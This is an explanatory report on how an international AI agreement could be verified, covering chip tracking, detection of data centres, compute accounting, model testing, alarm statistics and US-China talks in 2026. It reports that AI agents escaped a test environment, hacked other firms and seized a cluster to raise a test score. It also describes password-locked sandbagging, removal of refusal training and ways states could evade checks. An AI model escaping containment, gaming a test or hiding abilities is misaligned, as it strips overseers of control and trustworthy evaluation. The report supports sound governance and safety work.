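# What an international AI agreement should verify when its aim is to prevent misuse, loss of control or a race

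## The stages of AI development and what another state can see of each

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of promises between states about how they and the companies in their territory will build or use AI systems. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Such an agreement needs verification, which is any process that lets one member judge whether another is keeping its promises. A government that fears falling behind a rival is unlikely to hold back its own laboratories just because the rival has signed an agreement. Researchers have therefore put much work into methods of verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, one of which lists up to a hundred separate measures.

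Factories make chips, companies install them in data centres, developers use them to train an AI model, and the model goes through tests before people use it. An agreement could place a rule and a check at any stage, or layer, of this development pipeline. The verification object is the thing inspectors would count or examine at that layer, such as a chip, a training run or a file. Layers differ in observability, which is how reliably another state could learn what is happening there, with or without cooperation. They also differ in capability relevance, which is how much that knowledge would help a government judge, in time to act, whether the harm it fears is coming.

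| Layer | What physically exists | Trace it leaves | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Chip and memory factories, lithography machines | Sales records, customs entries, earnings reports | Chipmakers, suppliers, customs offices |
| Compute stock | Data centres full of AI chips | Cooling equipment, power draw, building permits | Owners, utilities, local authorities, anyone with satellite images |
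| Compute allocation | Chips at work on different jobs | Job logs, rental contracts | Cloud companies, AI developers |
| Training run | Thousands of chips on one job for months | Network traffic, power draw, logs, saved copies of the unfinished model | The developer and the data-centre operator |
| Model weights | A file that anyone with access can copy | Access logs | The developer |
| Testing | Test questions and the model's answers | Scores, internal reports | The developer, outside testers |
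| Deployment | Copies of the model running on chips | A public product, or only server logs | The developer, cloud companies |
| Use | Conversations, and what people do afterwards | Prompts and outputs | Users, the company that runs the service |

### Chips and the buildings that house them

Chip manufacture is the most concentrated stage of AI development. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips' circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre, and that the agreement's members could halt production if tracking failed. They think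 a secret factory for frontier chips will be infeasible for the next few years.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a given stock's computing power. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The sales figures come from earnings reports, analysts and the press, and for most estimates the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom.

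Koopmanschap and Barten use the same group's data to estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggling makes the chips harder to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals, and the non-profit C4ADS (2026), which found diverted chips in six months of government records, says its count is almost certainly too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats its figures on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds.

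A state's or company's compute stock is all the AI computing power it holds, and much of it sits in large buildings that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts can recognise an AI data centre from above by its cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and a nearby electrical substation. They can also use the fans to estimate the data centre's size. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. From this, their model estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI had used such methods to cover an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute by 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

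To estimate a site's computing power from its megawatts, an observer also needs to know the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, lists 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of about 1 kilowatt per chip for a site full of actual H100s. An observer who knew the power supply but guessed the chip wrong could misjudge the computing power by a factor of two.

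Small sites mostly escape this kind of search. Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size stands out because it needs large cooling equipment in a fairly small building, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At a tenth of that size, a site's chillers look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure relies on a single image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which detected every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, so intelligence agencies may well do better. But a state that deliberately hides its sites also improves its odds of avoiding detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

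### Training, inference and the size of a run

Training creates a model. The developer's chips process huge amounts of text, images or practice problems and adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Inference means running the trained model to get outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. Most chips that run AI models can also train them. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone under present conditions, therefore says that other states need a way to check any claim that a building full of chips does only inference.

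Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the total amount of arithmetic it takes. Multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed they reach in practice, and by the time. An H100 performs at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Suppose that 10,000 of them train one model for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of peak speed:

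10,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With 16-bit numbers, the chips would run at about half the speed, halving the total. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A site barely detectable by satellite could therefore perform several times as much computation in three months as the largest training runs of 2024.

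Even a complete list of sites would not show compute allocation, which is how a holder divides its chips between research, training, serving customers and other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. In 2025 about half went to research and training and half to inference. Satellites could not have shown that this was a change from the year before, when research and training had the larger share. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, largely because outsiders do not know how Google splits its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so the owners of the buildings often know things about them that other outsiders do not.

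A large training run looks different from other work to someone who can see inside the data center. Thousands of chips must keep exchanging their adjustments to the weights, which loads the network heavily, while text inference needs far less traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors could let groups of 128 chips keep fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, wide enough for text and too narrow for efficient training with other groups. They doubt that, without such limits, power readings and similar outside measurements would expose a state that disguises its workloads or spreads one run over many small sites. The UN Scientific Advisory Board seems more hopeful. It lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things that parties could verify today or soon,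 but adds that rivals who do not trust each other would first need more tamper-resistant hardware.

### From the weights to the user

Training produces a file that gives off no heat and takes up little room. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. If a developer declares the file, it can use a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the file, to prove later that a file shown to an inspector is the original, but not that nobody made a second copy.

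Testing produces scores and reports, which are mostly held by the developer. An outside tester has to be sure it is examining the right model, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the test has to measure what matters. There has been some progress on secrecy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Good measurement is further off, and MIRI wrote in 2026 that the abilities of AI models were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

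Deployment means running copies of the model, for the public or for the developer's own purposes. A public product is among the most visible parts of AI development, since any embassy can open an account and question the model. Baker and colleagues warn that such testing misses unadvertised deployments, such as a disinformation operation, a cyber-attack unit or risky research inside a laboratory. A dishonest operator might also recognise the testers and give them a tamer model. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring every running copy is difficult, and suggest locking the weights inside data centres that inspectors can watch closely.

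When people use a model, a company may store their conversations on its servers. These conversations contain the private affairs of a very large number of people. If the developer publishes the model's weights, users can run the model on their own machines, and then no company holds a record of their conversations.

### How one state can check another

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by how much help the monitored state must give. The methods that need no help, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means, include satellite and infrared images, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and informants. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers' offices need the state's permission. Location tracking and automatic reports from chips need an agreement on the hardware. Wasil and colleagues also list ways to cheat, such as pumping an underground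 site's heat into a large body of water, or making chips domestically to stay out of the customs records.

Inspections could begin almost at once. Inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and install cameras to make sure nothing leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

Devices could do part of the inspectors' work while revealing less of the host's secrets. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and learn only the result. A chip can also help prove its location by answering signals from several servers, because the delay limits how far away it can be. However, an attacker who extracts the chip's secret key could fake the answers. Other devices sit outside the chip, such as power meters and network taps that record the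 data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method of this kind, which supplies raw evidence of what a cluster did but does not search for undeclared clusters.

To check such records against real work, a verifier picks a sample of the jobs the operator has declared, runs them again on a computer that both sides trust, and compares the results. The verifier also has to check that the declared jobs account for all the chips' time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for only 7 million, the missing 200,000 would be enough for about 6 × 10²³ FLOP at the speed assumed above, or a hundredth of the 90-day run. The same gap every month would add up to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so the verifier has to keep a running total.

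Whistleblowing requires no new technology. American securities law gives informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million. Secret state projects are harder to expose this way. As Baker and colleagues note, success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

### What two surveys of verification concluded

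*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately adopts assumptions that make verification difficult. It assumes that developers can train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can achieve. It also assumes that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too.

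They concluded from these assumptions that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They rated a joint system to detect and respond to AI emergencies "no" today and only "maybe" after those five years. Rules on AI-enabled weapons remain difficult to verify, because the devices move about and no army wants to open them to inspection. Agreements to pool resources for a shared project can be verified now.

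In Harack and colleagues' plan for data centres, chips with confidential computing, or special devices in the network, produce cryptographic commitments to the data and code that pass through them. The two sides jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, and the inspected state sends its real data there in encrypted form. The computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, and an agreed program tests the data against the rules and releases only the verdict. The researchers think that developers might design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months, although the cost and difficulty at full scale are unknown. New features inside the chips would take several years, because chipmakers would have to design them and then replace much of the world's stock.

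Baker and colleagues address the narrower task of verifying how thousands of high-end chips are used over several months. They ask whether declared work happened as declared, whether it obeys the rules, whether known data centres do undeclared work, and whether there are undeclared data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors answer worst, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. They describe six largely independent ways to answer all four questions: security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The three that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until research has advanced much further.

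Both studies look weakest on undeclared data centres. If training spread across scattered sites works as well as Harack and colleagues assume, small sites matter, and these are the hardest for outside observers to spot. A neutral data centre doesn't help with a site that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten offer a partial answer. Once inspectors track all new chips, they need to find the hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI compute, so the hidden chips would matter less over time. However, better algorithms would offset this to some degree by letting the same chips do more.

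The "five years" forecast is also uncertain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts' estimates for hardware checks between rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Why visibility cannot settle the choice

Later stages of AI development tend to be harder for another state to observe, with public products as the main exception. Chips come from a few factories and data centres need power and cooling, whereas weights are only information and conversations take place wherever there are users. The evidence also becomes more sensitive at later stages. A list of data centres gives a rival little of direct use, as Baker and colleagues observe, while a full declaration of what those centres compute would contain the weights and algorithms. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve research, commercial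 products, intelligence analysis and the military, so an inspector who checks one of these uses may learn about the others. Better analytical tools increase this risk because they extract more secrets from the same harmless-looking data.

Chips are the most visible layer, but a count of them would include many that the leading AI developers don't use. Those developers do not use most of the world's 20 million or so H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Google and Meta run their advertising and recommendation systems on part of the rest. Training runs are closer to what governments worry about, but Daley calls training compute a warning indicator, distinct from capability itself. More efficient algorithms produce more capability from the same training compute, and reasoning models can gain abilities from extra computing at inference,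 with no new training run to observe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos showing that a developer could also train a large "teacher" model, never deploy it, and use it to produce a smaller model that stays under a compute limit.

Inspecting a finished model shows its capabilities fairly directly, but a government that wants to stop the weights from spreading may learn of the model only after someone has copied them. How much a government can usefully learn from each stage therefore depends on whether it fears misuse, loss of control or a race.

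The nuclear test ban shows that when a treaty leaves out an activity because it is hard to detect, states can continue it for decades. In early 1963, seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley recounts that the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, and both countries continued them for more than 25 years.

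## How to derive what to check from the harm an agreement should prevent

Whoever designs an AI agreement has to turn its aim into a claim that inspectors can check before choosing any instruments. A nuclear test ban prohibits explosions, which are single events that instruments can record, but AI has no equivalent. If a government wants to prevent an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, inspectors can't check a promise that this will never happen, but they could check a narrower claim, such as "no company in our territory sells access to a model that fails the agreed tests for refusing to help with pathogens". This claim specifies an actor (companies), a verification object (a model on sale), a condition (passing the tests) and the evidence that would settle a dispute (the scores).

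Which claims are most important to verify depends on the harm an agreement should prevent. The hardware firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives three examples of claims that engineers would like to make provable: that certain chips do only inference, that the model running on them has passed certain tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Some of the tools under development would serve several claims, but others work for only one, so the engineers want companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most.

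### Misuse, loss of control and racing

Misuse means a person, group or state uses a model to do harm. Loss of control means a model acts against its developers and they cannot stop it. Racing means states cut back on safety, or strike first, because they fear falling behind.

| Aim | Harmful event | Who acts | Last moment to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse | An attack carried out with a model's help, such as the release of a pathogen | The user | Before the user gets the decisive help or a copy of the weights |
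| Prevent loss of control | A model escapes or resists shutdown and goes on doing damage | The model, usually after a mistake by its developer | While the model runs only on machines that the developer can switch off |
| Limit racing | A state drops a safety measure it would otherwise have kept, or attacks a rival's AI programme | Governments, and companies under their protection | Before leaders conclude that they cannot afford to wait |

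For misuse, the last moment when an agreement can prevent harm depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a dangerous request or close the account at any time before the model answers. Once someone else has the weights, the company can do neither. Police and health authorities might still prevent an attack, but an agreement on AI no longer can. The think tank IFP points to research in which current models designed working viral genomes and did much better than virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. It worries about fields where defences take longer to build than attacks.

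What an agreement should check also depends on whose misuse it covers. Two rival governments can both want to keep terrorists from making a pathogen. If the agreement also covers their own hackers, each government has to restrain itself and prove that it has done so. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the American and Chinese agencies involved, suggests that weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest early topic for technical talks, since neither country wants the relevant abilities to spread to third parties. Cyber-attacks are more sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure.

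An incident in July 2026 came close to a lasting loss of control. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to IFP, several copies of unreleased models worked together and also took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Copies of the models would then be running on machines that no developer could switch off.

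No developer wants to lose control of its model. An inspector worried about loss of control is therefore looking mainly for carelessness and overconfidence, and the developer has some reason to help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the outcome depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well people can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Most of this happens before anyone outside the company can use the model.

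Racing differs from the other two harms because it depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to pull ahead may drop its safety rules as quickly as one that is right. To limit racing, an agreement has to give each side good evidence that the other is keeping its promises, because an absence of bad news may not reassure a frightened government. Racing also makes the other harms more likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei lists loss of control, misuse for cyber-attacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, and says a commercial "race to the bottom" can make them worse. This is one reason many proposals combine several aims without saying so.

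### Three tests of relevance

A layer's capability relevance is easier to judge with three tests, which are this text's own framing rather than an established standard:

1. Can the harm occur without passing through this layer?
2. Does the layer look different under compliance and violation?
3. Does the evidence come before the harm is irreversible?

The OpenAI incident shows why it matters whether a layer can be bypassed. Under an agreement that required tests only before a model's public release, inspectors would have had nothing to examine, because the models that escaped were unreleased. But a layer that can be bypassed can still be useful. If the bypass is slow or expensive, closing the easy route still delays actors, and inspectors can concentrate on the few who are able to take the hard one.

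A layer is relevant to the extent that an observer who could see everything there could tell compliance from violation. A data centre draws much the same power whether its model is helping students with homework or helping criminals break into a bank, so even a perfect power meter would be almost useless for detecting misuse. The users' conversations would differ completely in the two cases, which makes them highly relevant, but another state has hardly any way to read them. Assessing relevance separately from observability helps to show which problems a better instrument could solve. In this case, a way to search conversations while preserving privacy might help, but a better power meter would not.

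How often inspectors should check depends on how fast the harm develops. If a large data centre takes two years to build, inspectors who visit yearly would find it before it opened. But inspectors who check access logs yearly might learn that somebody copied a model's weights eleven months earlier, too late to get them back. Late evidence can still deter a government, which may decide not to cheat if it expects to be exposed. The threat of exposure deters a terrorist much less, and may not deter an escaped model at all.

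These tests can give different results for the same layer, depending on the agreement's aim. A complete record of how many chips each country owns could be quite useful to a government judging whether its rival is preparing to overtake it, but would be of little use against a small group that needs only a few chips to run a stolen model.

### How much an alarm should change a government's mind

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Probability theory can measure that gain in confidence. The numbers in the following example are invented.

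Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating, and it can choose between two checks. The sensitive check detects 90% of violations but raises a false alarm in 20% of honest cases. The strict check detects only 50% of violations but raises a false alarm in 1% of honest cases. Out of 1,000 such cases, the rival would be cheating in 50 and honest in 950.

| | Sensitive check | Strict check |
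|---|---|---|
| Alarms among the 50 cheats | 45 | 25 |
| Alarms among the 950 honest cases | 190 | 9.5 |
| Chance of cheating after an alarm | 45 / 235 ≈ 19% | 25 / 34.5 ≈ 72% |
| Chance of cheating after no alarm | 5 / 765 ≈ 0.7% | 25 / 965.5 ≈ 2.6% |

An alarm from the sensitive check is wrong about four times out of five, even though the check detects nearly all violations. It wrongly flags a fifth of honest cases, and honest cases are so common that these false alarms outnumber the violations. The government could not reasonably impose sanctions on this evidence, but it could use it to decide where to send inspectors. When the sensitive check raises no alarm, the estimated probability of a violation falls from 5% to 0.7%, which is reassuring. The strict check provides better grounds for an accusation, but it misses half the violations, so a government relying on it alone would learn fairly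 little from a year without alarms.

The government can also use the two checks in sequence, applying the strict one only to the 235 cases that the sensitive one flagged. About 22.5 cheats and 1.9 honest cases then remain, and the chance that a remaining case is a cheat rises to 92%. This assumes that the errors of the two checks are independent, which they might not be, since a state with a well-hidden data centre could escape both for the same reason. The sequence also finds only 45% of all cheats, even fewer than the strict check alone.

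Which check is better depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If F is the harm from reacting to a false alarm and M is the harm from ignoring a real violation, reacting is worthwhile on average when the probability of cheating is above F / (F + M). For example, inspectors might suspect a developer of running a dangerous model without proper containment. If missing a real case would be nine times as bad as stopping an honest developer's work for a few weeks, the threshold is 10%, and the 19% from the sensitive check is enough to justify stopping the work.

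The threshold can rise when a government responds to an alarm by abandoning its own safety rules, because a false alarm then starts the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and only an alarm from the strict check exceeds it. A government could instead choose a milder first response, such as requesting an inspection, which lowers F and makes weaker evidence useful again.

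Slow violations give a verifier more chances to detect them. If a state cheats continuously for four years and the strict check has an independent 50% chance of detecting it each year, the chance of at least one detection is 94%. An honest state under the same check would have a 4% chance of a false alarm over the four years. With the sensitive check, that chance would be 59%, and by then its rival might no longer take alarms seriously. Repeated checks are well suited to detecting the slow growth of a country's compute stock, but they help much less against the theft of a weights file, which may happen in a single night.

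The result also depends on how suspicious the government was at the start. After the same alarm from the sensitive check, an ally that began with a 1% suspicion should think cheating 4% likely, while a rival that began with 30% should think it 66% likely. A verification system that satisfies friendly governments may therefore fail to satisfy hostile ones, even when both reason correctly from the same evidence.

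### What governments and companies asked for in 2026

The public record of 2026 contains no agreed statement of the harm an AI agreement should prevent. In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to start government talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesman explained that the two countries needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance, but named no harm. The US government had issued no matching statement when an Asia Society analysis came out. Its author expected any cooperation to begin with cybersecurity and biological misuse, and to reach loss of control and self-improving AI only in the most optimistic case.

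Others expected the talks to focus on competition. An analysis from Fudan University predicted that they would lean towards export controls and the governance of models because trade negotiators were coordinating them. By July the reported agenda covered both the risks of powerful models and the tensions of the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

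On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures a few days later (Willison, 2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems". They were thus mainly concerned with loss of control. They saw racing as an obstacle to preventing it, because they thought competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately delaying the arrival of AI of a given capability. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted these tools ready for later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

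That summer, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a different reason for pacing. Axios quotes him as saying that society might need time to "harden around" new levels of capability. More time to repair software or improve defences against disease would help against misuse and some escaped models. The extra time would not by itself make a developer better at controlling its own model. So two people can both support pacing but want inspectors to check different things.

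IFP calls the term vague and proposes a conditional version. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to products for customers. A verifier would then need to know how the company divides its compute. IFP also names a harm that doesn't fit neatly under any of the three aims. A company whose internal models were far better than the ones it sells to the public could gain great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. An agreement that covered only attacks, loss of control and races between states might miss this.

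In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman agreed. Amodei also outlined a series of international agreements in order of difficulty, summarised in the Associated Press article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons or allowing users to make them. A harder one would require tests for cyber and biological dangers before release. The hardest of the three would set a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself.

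This order reflects how willing governments might be to sign each promise, which doesn't match how easy each is to verify. A promise not to use AI for biological weapons is easy to sign, but to verify it inspectors would have to find a secret laboratory. A promise not to *allow users* to do so is easier to verify, because an outside tester can try to break the safeguards of a known model. Both promises address misuse, but the small change in wording means inspectors check a model's safeguards instead of searching for laboratories.

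The speed limit has two aims. Amodei worries mostly about losing control of self-improving AI, but also compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each country its deterrent, which is an argument about racing. To judge control, an inspector would want to know whether people supervise the work closely enough. If the aim is to prevent a race, the comparison between the two countries matters more, and a government might tolerate fast progress as long as its rival was no faster.

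Anthropic's other requests make the aims harder to separate. Berkowitz reports that the company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, wanted the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, require tests of frontier models, and have the power to stop unsafe ones. The tests might prevent misuse or loss of control anywhere. The chip ban would help the United States stay ahead, and the Chinese government could easily see it as an attempt to win the race. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that the plan would concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic.

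When Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both say the dialogue will cover "risks and benefits". The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Neither announcement defines an incident. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such a channel could help against a botnet that is still spreading, but a warning about stolen weights would come too late to prevent the theft.

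Trump accepted the channel but said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he still opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called on both countries to address security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump sees falling behind as the danger and rules as a possible cause. An agreement that limits the race would have to overcome this objection directly.

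Trump and Xi agreed on one military principle. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The principle is presumably meant to prevent an attack that no person decided on, which is closest to loss of control. Bessent added that competition would continue and called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyber-attacks. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

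### From "human control" to a checkable claim

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims", a step that these statements leave out. It discusses three complementary approaches to verifying such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Its method could serve several aims because it addresses a broad harm, risks that cross national borders. The paper also considers how the United States and China could develop verification technology that both trust. Some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and the researchers think that practical arrangements will need further testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

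A claim also needs a standard that both sides accept. In April, Anthropic gave only selected institutions access to its Mythos model, then opened it to the public after adding safeguards. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong objects that the standards for judging such a model come mostly from American institutions and apply to American products. Outsiders learn little about who carried out the assessment. A Chinese inspector would therefore learn less from a certificate that Mythos had passed than the word "passed" implies. The agreement would have to name the tests, the tester and the version of the model.

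Xi and Bessent have both endorsed "human control", but turning that phrase into something an agreement can check will take much more work. As a rule on military use, it could become the claim that "no AI system can start a major military operation without the approval of a named officer." That claim would be hard to check, because a weapon that waits for approval may look exactly like one that does not, and the first clear evidence of a violation might be an attack.

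The same phrase could be read as a rule for developers: "no unreleased model may reach the internet until outside evaluators have approved its containment." This rule covers the kind of model that escaped in July, and evidence of compliance or violation could be available before an escape. A company that broke the rule would also have different access logs and network settings from one that followed it. The evaluators would need to work inside the company. Amodei has proposed something similar, in which outside evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News reports that Anthropic has committed to this and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. These promises concern evaluators in general, however, and neither company has offered the same access to inspectors from a rival state.

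## Preventing misuse by checking release, access and use

People misuse a model after its developer has finished building it, so the most useful checks come late in the development pipeline. A government that wants to keep terrorists from using AI needs to know who can reach a model, which safeguards it has and what people do with it. It would learn almost none of this by counting chips, because an attack may need very little computing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on a simulated break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that one long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that got less far.

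The checks that can work depend on who holds the weights. When outsiders use a model on a company's servers, the company can screen them, and an inspector can check that it does. When a developer publishes the weights, the last decision an inspector can check is the decision to publish. When a state uses AI in its own cyber or military operations, the government that signed the agreement is also the user, and it will especially want to hide those operations from the inspector's government.

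Harack and colleagues judge deployment harder to regulate than development in all these settings. Whether a use is misuse depends heavily on context, since a bank's own security staff and a burglar may ask a model the same question about the same software. The evidence is also private or secret. A few conversations may be enough to help someone build a weapon, so a verifier can't safely ignore most conversations. Most methods of proving that a particular model produced a particular answer are many times slower than running the model.

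### Testing a model before wide deployment

Baker and colleagues give an example of a rule that avoids many of these difficulties. Before deploying a future frontier model at scale, a developer would have to run agreed tests of how much it increases access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results indicated an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce the risk and show with further tests that it had done so. The developer still controls the model at this point, so acting on a failed test can prevent harm, and no inspector has to read customers' conversations.

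The inspectors' tests should depend on how the developer plans to release the model. For a hosted model, they should attack the whole service, including its filters, as a criminal would. For a model whose weights will be public, they should test what it can do after someone removes its safeguards. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI's own testers hardly needed to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, because they got past its occasional refusals by asking a few more times.

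Inspectors therefore need more access than a customer's account gives them. Baker and colleagues add that a test of a public product cannot show why a model is unsafe. Someone may have trained its safeguards away, which might be a deliberate violation, or the safeguards may never have been good enough, which might only mean that the agreement needs better tests.

A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks unless the prompt contains a password. Inspectors can try to bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further. To do this, they need to work with the weights, the developer's most valuable secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest protecting both sides' secrets with confidential computing, but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a capable state, which is the kind of opponent an international agreement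 has to assume.

The tests are also a problem, because evaluators are falling behind the models. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's centre for testing AI, calls for public, standardised tests. These would help with Dong's complaint that mostly American institutions set the standards, because Chinese experts could see what "passed" means. But a developer who knows the questions can train a model to do well on them, and a published set of questions about pathogens could help a terrorist. Harack and colleagues recommend open testing infrastructure with secret test content. The two governments could perhaps agree publicly on the method and the pass mark, and each bring its own secret questions.

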